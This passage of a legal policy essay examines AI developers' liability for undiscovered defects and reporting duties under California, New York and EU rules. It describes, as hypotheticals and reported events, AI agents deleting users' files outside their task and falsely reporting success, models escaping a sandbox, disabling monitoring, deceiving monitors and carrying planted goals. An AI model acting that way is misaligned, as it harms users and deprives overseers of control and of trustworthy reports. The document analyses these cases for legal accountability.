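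The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has this risk. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who wrote the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the Commission's AI Office can enforce the duties from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

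| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Sent only to an authority | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same | Full model report; incident reports |
| Possible redactions in published documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
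| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | No provision | Relies on the EU's whistleblower directive; discourages retaliation |

The EU's regulator receives far more information than American regulators do. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires the developer to submit a model report by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office can allow a short delay. The developer must include every test result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how it ran the tests, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It can redact the report only where national security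 law requires it to.

In California and New York, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full version for five years.

### Most product defects are not catastrophes

The memo in variant A of the deleted-files case would probably not fall under either American law. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If an agent destroyed $300 worth of files on each of four million laptops, the loss would total $1.2 billion, but the developer could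 argue that these were four million small incidents.

The European duties may cover the memo. The code lists "misalignment with human intent" among the possible sources of systemic risk, and an agent that deletes the wrong files and then reports success fits that description. The finding would belong in the model report if it came from the developer's tests of systemic risk or helped to explain the results of those tests. The code also requires the developer to file an incident report within 15 days of learning that its model caused serious harm to property. The loss of one user's photographs would be unlikely to qualify, but hundreds of similar losses might.

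### How the EU code defines the state of the art

The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as best. A developer that only matches its competitors' practices may therefore fall short of the state of the art. The European Court of Justice similarly refused to judge producers by the practices of their industry.

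The definition does not mention publication, so a secret method could arguably be at the forefront of research. But the glossary also refers to more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art, and a developer's secret method could equally be one of those. The drafters were describing how a developer should manage risk and probably did not consider which research a court may count against the developer.

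Whatever the definition covers, a developer that follows the code must consider what it has learned from monitoring its model, from serious incidents and from near misses. A claimant could cite the code to show that regulators expect a developer to have access to its own files and use them. The code does not bind a court interpreting the 2024 Product Liability Directive, but it supports the view that those files are accessible to the company.

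### What a competitor can learn from each channel

In variant B, a competitor had found the dangerous pattern and kept it private. Suppose instead that the competitor had disclosed the finding before the agent went on sale, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

If the competitor published the finding and its method in a transparency report, both would be accessible from that day, even if the developer's staff never read the report. But the American laws require only summaries of the assessments and their results, so the competitor could comply without explaining how it found the pattern.

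If the competitor sent the finding only to an authority, the developer would have no lawful way to read it. California exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests, and only officials who need the assessments may see them. Reports to the AI Office are also confidential. Officials can share some reports with other agencies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could do so through an existing platform for financial regulators. This sharing would not inform any more producers. The finding would still be outside what Tesauro calls the information circuit of the scientific community, so it probably would not count against the developer in variant B.

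Part of a confidential report may become public later. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. New York's first such report is due in 2028. If either state reported that several developers had caught agents disabling their monitoring software, any producer that could read the report would have reason to test for this.

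A redacted summary can reveal a risk without revealing how anyone found it. If a developer disclosed that an agent sometimes deletes files outside its task and reports success, other developers would have a specific reason to suspect their own agents. They could check without knowing the original method, by giving an agent a few hundred folders to tidy. If the developer disclosed only that an internal signal predicts sabotage, and removed the details for security reasons, others might need months to rediscover the method. Until then, the defect would be discoverable to them only if published methods could reveal it. If the developer disclosed only that it had removed "certain test results" to protect trade secrets, others would not even have a specific risk to suspect.

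Confidentiality changes little for a developer that submits a report. The developer still has the finding in its own files, and the authority now has a dated copy. California's exemption concerns requests to public agencies, so a claimant can still ask a court to order the developer to hand over its copy.

### Employees who report a danger

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of covered employees. The interpretability researcher who wrote the memo in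 variant A might not be in that group, and SB 53 would probably not protect the researcher anyway, because the memo does not describe a catastrophic risk. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 does not protect reports to the press or to other scientists. An employee who uses the channels it does protect may alert the state to a danger without making the finding accessible to other producers.

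Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The sharing requirement could help a claimant seeking punitive damages in California, since proof that the board received a report and did nothing might show that senior managers approved of the wrongdoing.

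MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's legislators left whistleblower protection out of the final Act. The EU code treats a company's refusal to retaliate as one sign of a healthy risk culture. The experts who led the code's drafting considered existing legal protection limited and recommended that the AI Office set up its own whistleblower channel, with anonymous communication and options for public disclosure. An employee who lawfully went public with a finding would make it accessible to everyone.

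### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's published framework required special safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that the company did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

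OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

Outsiders could read OpenAI's conclusion and argue about the wording of the framework. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. But critics had little chance to check the basis for the company experts' judgement. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow a safety framework that the developer itself writes and is the first to interpret. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

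The Midas Project also alleged in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the claim is correct, other developers could not learn from OpenAI's internal assessments of these risks, however careful they were.

### The July attack and California's reporting duty

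OpenAI apparently did not have to report the July attack on Hugging Face under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, so the state could argue that the exclusion did not apply. It would still have to prove that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased and that the models had deceived OpenAI, which they did not necessarily do by escaping through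 a software flaw.

New York adopted the same definition of an incident, so its shorter deadline would not have closed this gap. The European code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even when nobody is injured. It is less clear whether that deadline applies when the developer is testing an unreleased model outside the EU.

Even if SB 53 had covered the attack, OpenAI's report to the state would have been confidential. Other developers learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to publish accounts of it. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed cases of models escaping containment, but other developers may have had such cases without disclosing them.

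In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had told KQED after the attack that he still considered it strong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was calling the gap in its coverage a mistake.

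### What a missed report could prove in court

The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act rules out a private right of action, so an injured person cannot claim compensation under the act merely because a developer failed to report. Under California's law, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. But both laws leave existing remedies in place, so a claimant can use a breach of either as evidence in a negligence or product liability case.

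California courts presume negligence if a defendant's violation of a statute injured someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way it was meant to prevent. Losing photographs is not the kind of injury SB 53 was meant to prevent. Suppose instead that a developer discovers on 1 March that a model has deceived its monitoring system in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer does not report this by 16 March, and in May the model attacks a hospital's computers and 60 patients are seriously hurt. SB 53 was clearly meant to prevent this kind of harm, but the patients must also prove that a report would have prevented their injuries. That is difficult because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to withdraw a model from use.

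A breach of the reporting deadline is likely to be more useful as proof of what the developer knew. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the attorney general has to prove that the developer discovered it and when. The patients could use the same evidence to show that the developer knew of the danger in March. In New York the deadline can also start when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so proving a breach there may show only that the developer should have recognised the danger. A settlement in which the developer admits nothing would not prove that it knew of the danger or should have recognised it.

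A misleading publication could be stronger evidence. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A claimant could compare the published summary with the full version that the developer must keep. If the developer removed the worst result and described the rest as reassuring, a jury might infer that it understood the danger and hid it. To win a fraud claim, the claimant would usually have to show that she relied on the summary, and few customers read such documents.

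In Europe, a product is presumed defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement. A late report to the AI Office would probably not trigger this presumption, because it concerns the developer's paperwork and not the product. Breaching the AI Act's requirement to reduce systemic risks would be more likely to trigger it. Departing from the code is not enough by itself, since the code is voluntary.

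Reporting a serious incident on time also creates evidence. Samwald and colleagues wrote that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the report still records what the developer knew when it was filed. If the same fault injured someone a month later, the developer could hardly claim not to have known about it.

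## Legal rules for defendants who lead the science

A developer that reports an incident on time gives later claimants a dated record of what it knew, while one that never looked for the problem has nothing to report. Which developer is better off in a product liability case depends on what the court counts as knowledge. Legislators and judges can choose from at least four rules.

Under rule 1, a court counts only accessible knowledge and ignores the defendant's unpublished findings. This is the literal reading of recital 52 of the 2024 Directive. Under rule 2, the court adds the defendant's actual knowledge, so a developer cannot claim that a defect was undiscoverable if its own staff had discovered it. Under rule 3, the court also adds what the defendant's own methods would have revealed if it had used them. Under rule 4, there is no development risks defence, and the developer is liable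 even if nobody could have found the defect.

The New Jersey judges in *Beshada* briefly adopted something like rule 4 for missing warnings. *Liability for Unknown Risks*, an economic analysis by Faure, Visscher and Weber, reported that only Luxembourg and Finland in Europe had dropped the defence for all products.

### What a test is worth to the developer

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that has a 10% chance of having a serious defect. A test costs €2 million and always finds the defect. Fixing the defect costs €5 million. If the developer releases the agent with the defect, users suffer €100 million of harm. No outside scientist knows of the defect or has a test that would find it.

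Without the test, the expected harm is 10% of €100 million, or €10 million. A developer that tests and fixes any defect pays €2 million for the test and has a 10% chance of paying another €5 million for the fix, an average of €2.5 million. Testing saves €7.5 million overall, but the rule determines whether the developer gets any of that saving.

| Expected cost in € million | No test | Test, and fix any defect | Test, but fix nothing |
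|---|---|---|---|
| To the developer, rule 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| To the developer, rule 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 12 |
| To the developer, rule 3 | 10 | 2.5 | 12 |
| To the developer, rule 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 12 |
| To developer and users together | 10 | 2.5 | 12 |

A developer that cares only about these costs will not test for defects under rules 1 and 2. Rule 2 adds the developer's actual knowledge to the legal standard, which changes only what the developer does about a defect it has already found. Under rule 2 it spends €5 million on the fix to avoid paying €100 million, whereas under rule 1 it could keep the €5 million and leave users with the loss. Under rules 3 and 4, testing and fixing is the cheapest course.

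Faure and colleagues explain why liability based only on actual knowledge produces too little research. If a study shows that a product is safer than its maker thought, the maker can save money on precautions, but if it shows that the product is more dangerous, the maker has to spend more. The company that pays for the study therefore loses money on the findings that are most useful to everyone else. Faure and colleagues conclude that courts should consider what the company should have known, and would accept the defence only where further research would have cost more than it was worth.

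In the example, the test is worth €9.5 million because it offers a 10% chance of preventing €100 million of harm at a cost of €5 million. A court following their advice would refuse the defence if the test cost €2 million and allow it if the test cost €12 million. This limit brings rule 3 close to negligence, as Jane Stapleton predicted of any such defence, though in Europe the producer would still have to prove the defence. Faure and colleagues also think that courts should expect more knowledge from companies that can acquire it cheaply, and that some companies might have to know more than the state of scientific knowledge. A developer with the model, the logs and an interpretability team is a good candidate for this higher standard.

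### What the figures leave out

The zeros in the table are too low, because users who cannot win in strict liability can still sue for negligence. They would argue that a careful company spends €2 million to avoid an expected loss of €9.5 million. If the developer thinks such claims have more than a one-in-four chance of succeeding in full, testing is cheaper even under rule 1. Testing is also cheaper if the developer expects a disaster to cost it more than €25 million in lost business. A regulator that can demand the test has a similar effect. Developers already do a lot of testing, though no court has applied rule 3 to them.

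Insurance can weaken the incentive to test again. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that a company may prefer to stay ignorant if it can buy insurance before it learns whether its activity is dangerous. In the example, an insurer might cover an untested agent for €10 million. The developer will test only if doing so lowers the premium by more than €2.5 million. Such a discount is doubtful if AI insurance develops like cyber insurance. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that most cyber insurers base their prices on a company's revenue and industry because they can't tell how secure the company is.

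A developer also cannot lose more than it owns. If its assets are worth €15 million, not testing costs it at most €1.5 million on average, so it will take the risk. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the same problem for catastrophes that would bankrupt even the largest developers. Under strict liability, a company worth less than a trillion dollars has no financial reason to prefer a 1% risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage to a 1% risk of causing five trillion. He thinks negligence law does better, because a careful company has some chance of paying nothing. Rule 3 has the same advantage over rule 4, because under rule 3 a developer that ran its methods and found nothing could still plead the defence.

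Real tests also miss problems. Anthropic's auditing agent found the planted goal in 13% of its attempts. A test with that success rate would be worth only about €1.2 million in the example, so no developer would pay €2 million to run it once, whatever the liability rule.

### Choosing what to study

A company that does most of the research on its own product can shape the state of scientific knowledge, and therefore its defence, by choosing what to study. A regulator can check whether a drug trial was sound, but the maker's researchers usually choose the hypothesis and the variables. If they never study how the drug interacts with a common painkiller, no data on the combination will exist, and the maker can later say truthfully that the danger was not scientifically known.

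Something similar may be happening in AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives lead corporate laboratories to concentrate on theoretical risks and neglect the harms their released products cause. A developer might run thousands of tests of whether its model helps with biological weapons and none of whether it deletes a user's photographs. Under rules 1 and 2, the developer would benefit from this even if it had not chosen its tests with a lawsuit in mind.

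Stolker (1990) wrote in *Objections to the Development Risk Defence* that, because the defence depends on knowledge at the date of release, a less scrupulous producer may do as little research as possible and sell quickly. He had no doubt that a producer should be liable if further research would have revealed the defect, but he couldn't see whether the duty to research would end after one extra year or five.

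Stolker also thought that the defence should fail if anyone had found the defect, unless the discovery was a fluke, because finding it showed that it could be found. It was the wrong question, in Stolker's view, whether a Dutch manufacturer should have known of a Finnish monograph or a secret project in an American laboratory. On this reasoning the developer would lose in both variants A and B. Seven years later, the European Court of Justice ruled out this approach by requiring that the knowledge be accessible. The Court's solution is fairer to the developer in variant B, though Stolker's reading fits the words of the 1985 Directive at least as well.

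Under rule 4, the developer in the example saves €7.5 million by testing, so a producer that is liable anyway still has a reason to investigate its products whenever a test can lead to a fix. Supporters of the defence had reversed the research argument, claiming that such a producer has no reason to investigate. That is true only where the producer could do nothing with the result.

Stolker found the arguments on both sides unconvincing and based his conclusion on insurance. He argued that the party best able to insure should bear the loss, so national laws should leave out the defence. European insurers had estimated the premium for medicines at 0.05% to 0.6% of sales, or roughly 1 to 15 cents on a $25 drug. Stolker thought a cap on liability would have been worth more to producers than the defence they had fought for.

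### Whether rule 2 punishes the careful developer

A developer that sells an agent after its own test revealed a defect is liable under rule 2, while one that sells an agent with the same defect but never looked for it may have a defence. This seems perverse, and Ramakrishnan gives reasons to take the problem seriously. A company that investigates its product creates evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew, which can bring punitive damages. American regulators can demand tests from makers of drugs, chemicals and cars, but society relies unusually heavily on AI developers themselves to understand the risks of AI.

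But the first developer is liable only because it sold the agent with a defect it had found. A careful company would have fixed the defect and paid €2.5 million on average, whether rule 1 or rule 2 applied.

The objection is stronger when the fix is imperfect. Suppose that releasing the defective agent would also cost the developer €30 million in lost business, and that the best fix prevents only nine-tenths of both the harm and the lost business. Without a test, the developer expects to lose €3 million in business under either rule. Under rule 1, testing and fixing costs it €2.8 million on average, so it tests. Under rule 2, the average cost rises to €3.8 million, because a developer that finds the defect must also pay for the €10 million of harm that the fix fails to prevent. The developer therefore does not test, and the expected harm to users is €10 million instead of €1 million.

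Under rule 3, the same developer would expect to lose €13 million by not testing, so it would again choose to test. The answer to the objection is therefore to go further than rule 2, at least for methods the developer already has.

Rule 3 has a similar weakness at the stage of building tools. A developer that has never built an interpretability tool cannot be liable for failing to use it. If building the test in the original example cost another €6 million, building it, running it and fixing the defect would cost €8.5 million on average, still less than the €10 million of expected harm. The developer would build the test under rule 4 but not under rule 3, which lets it keep its defence if it has no test. A court could extend rule 3 to methods that the developer ought to have built, but it would then face Stolker's question about years of research, which the *Beshada* judges thought no jury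 could answer. The problem may be smaller in practice, since developers also build such tools to make their models work better.

Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would overcome the reluctance to investigate. Under any rule, a claimant must show that the defendant's product caused the harm, so a company benefits when harm is hard to trace to its product. His example is a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If criminals use the published model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model was used, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs. Under negligence law, the developer would at least have to worry that a jury would find it careless to choose the riskier release.

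Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider damages beyond compensation for developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause, or that hire no independent investigators. For catastrophes, he would also consider these damages where a developer failed to use a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted. These penalties would apply only after a claimant won, so they would not help a user whose claim failed because of the defence. He does not expect them to be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

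### Written records

If what a company knows can count against it, its lawyers may advise it to write less down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes legal guidance that warns businesses about putting such knowledge in writing. In one example, an engineer emails his supervisor about a possible design problem, and the guidance treats the email as the danger.

In cybersecurity, this advice has affected what investigators learn. Insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation of a security breach. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), those lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the record turns up in a lawsuit. As a result, insurers often can't tell which safeguards work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds no reason to think that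 AI will avoid this problem.

A return to rule 1 would not remove this pressure. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts already admit internal safety reports as proof of what a company knew. A claimant in a negligence case would ask for those reports whatever the rule in strict liability. A developer can also leave only so much unwritten, because engineers who want to repair a faulty training script need to know what it did, and they can't rely on spoken accounts for long.

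Rule 3 reduces the benefit of not writing findings down, because if the developer's method would have revealed the defect, it makes no difference whether anyone recorded it. In Europe, the producer has to prove the defence, so a developer that ran the method and found nothing would want a careful record of that result.

### Whose knowledge is the company's

To apply rule 2, a court has to decide what it means for a company to know something. It could count only what senior managers knew, as California does for punitive damages. That test is easy to apply, but it gives executives a reason not to ask what their employees know. If the court counts what any employee knew, a tester's passing hunch might be enough, and the company would have no good way to disprove it.

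Knowledge can also be scattered across teams. One team may have seen the agent delete files outside its task, while another has noticed that the agent's reports of success are unreliable. If the two teams never talk, no one at the company knows that customers could lose files without realising it.

A more workable approach is to start from the company's records. The court would ask whether a competent member of the safety staff who read the records on this product and this kind of behaviour would have recognised the defect. It would not need to trace who had opened which memo. The court should also count an unwritten finding if a witness can prove it. Otherwise, the developer could avoid liability by not writing down its most serious findings.

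Monitoring logs are harder to classify. Conversations that an automated auditor has already marked as bad are findings, so they should count under a records test. Ten million conversations that nobody has examined are more like raw material that someone would have to search, so they matter under rule 3, where the court considers what the company's methods would have revealed.

Stolker warned that experts would struggle to reconstruct what science could have revealed five or ten years earlier. Rerunning the old method on a stored model would make this easier, but the experts may still disagree about how many runs a reasonable developer would have paid for. Neither question arises under rule 4.

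### Protecting research and sharing findings

Legislators could try to keep rule 2 while making it safer for developers to look for defects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes legal protection for people who test models in good faith. Testers would have to follow published rules, disclose their findings responsibly and not misuse confidential data. In return, developers could not sue them or suspend their accounts for legitimate testing. Developers could promise much of this by contract without waiting for a law.

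This protection is mainly for outside researchers. It should increase published knowledge, which counts against a producer under rules 1, 2 and 3, but it would not ease a developer's worry about its own files. If legislators made internal findings inadmissible, they would in effect restore rule 1, and the user in variant A would lose her best evidence. They could instead rule out punitive damages where a developer recorded a finding and acted on it promptly, while preserving her right to compensation. Ramakrishnan warns that abolishing punitive damages altogether would have a serious drawback, because compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful. A narrow exception would keep most of the deterrent.

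Developers could also pool their findings. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes safety research as a public good that liability alone does not supply, because much of the benefit goes to others. If five developers sell similar agents, one shared €2 million test could replace five separate ones and save €8 million. With pooling, the competitor's discovery in variant B would have reached the developer before it released its agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the government run an incident database, accept anonymised reports and send bulletins to the industry.

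However, under rules 1 and 2, a developer that joins a pool can lose its defence, because it can no longer argue, as a developer outside the pool can, that the other members' findings were inaccessible. Courts could correct this by treating the pool's findings as accessible to any developer that could have joined on reasonable terms. Under rule 4, a developer has no defence to lose, so it would join if the findings were useful.

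Competition law limits how developers can pool safety findings. The European Union and the United States prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and a safety purpose does not automatically excuse one. Developers can justify exchanging test results about a known defect more easily than exchanging prices, release dates or plans for future models. An agreement that nobody will release a model until everyone has fixed the defect would be riskier still, even if it were sensible. A pool that shuts out smaller rivals could also be risky. An independent body could collect the findings and remove commercial details, as long as it keeps enough detail for members to run the test.

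### Secrecy as evidence

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes putting pressure on developers that keep their practices closed by requiring them to prove that their models did not cause a reported harm. Developers that registered their training practices with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognised standard.

That proposal concerns causation, but courts could treat knowledge in a similar way. If a developer had a relevant method but withholds the results from the court, or cannot show that it ran the method, the court would infer that the method would have revealed the defect. The developer could rebut the inference by running the method on a stored copy of the model, which in the example costs €2 million. This approach would make rule 3 much easier to apply, since the developer has the model, the method and the records. In Europe, it would mostly make case outcomes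 more predictable, because the developer already bears the burden of proof. In a Californian warning case, where the claimant bears that burden, it could change who wins.

Courts should not draw the inference merely because a developer never published its results. Anthropic and OpenAI had a security reason to withhold the cryptographic weaknesses they found. A developer can still show an unpublished finding to a judge under a confidentiality order, and refusing to do so is much more suspicious than not publishing.

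### Defects that no test could find

Under rule 3, users bear the loss from a defect that no test could find, while under rule 4 the developer bears it. Suppose the agent also has a 1% chance of containing such a defect, which would again cause €100 million of harm. The expected loss is €1 million, and neither users nor the developer can reduce it by testing. The developer can raise its price, buy insurance or decide not to release the agent. If the product is valuable enough, withholding it may do more damage than the defect would. Faure and colleagues recall that American manufacturers agreed to sell a swine flu vaccine only after the federal government accepted that injured people could sue the government but not the manufacturers.

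Recent proposals differ on how far liability without a defence should extend. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which summarises a model law, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes they cause. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide product by product, according to the kind of risk that remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would exclude AI financial advisers, because a market crash hits all their clients at once and no insurer can cover that. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that many victims already have health or other insurance, so customers would pay twice for the same protection, through their own premiums and through higher prices.

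Geistfeld's objection has less force for the deleted photographs, which few people insure. The losses are also small enough for an insurer to cover, although a flaw in every copy of a model could hurt many customers in the same week. So there is a reasonable case for rule 4 in consumer products like this agent. If legislators keep the defence, rule 3 is a better fit than rule 2 for a company that leads the science, as long as the method was worth its cost. Judges applying the existing European text can reach rule 2 by treating a company's files as accessible to it, and at least part of rule 3 by treating its methods the same way.

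### The three variants under each rule

The table assumes that published methods could not have revealed the dangerous pattern and that the method in variant C was private. If a published method could have revealed the pattern, the defence would fail under the first three rules in every variant.

| | Variant A: the developer had recorded the pattern | Variant B: only a competitor had found it | Variant C: the developer had a method that would have found it, but did not run it |
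|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: accessible knowledge only | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds |
| Rule 2: plus actual knowledge | Defence fails | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds |
| Rule 3: plus what the developer's own methods would have revealed | Defence fails | Defence succeeds, unless the developer's own methods would have revealed the pattern | Defence fails |
| Rule 4: no defence | Developer liable | Developer liable | Developer liable |
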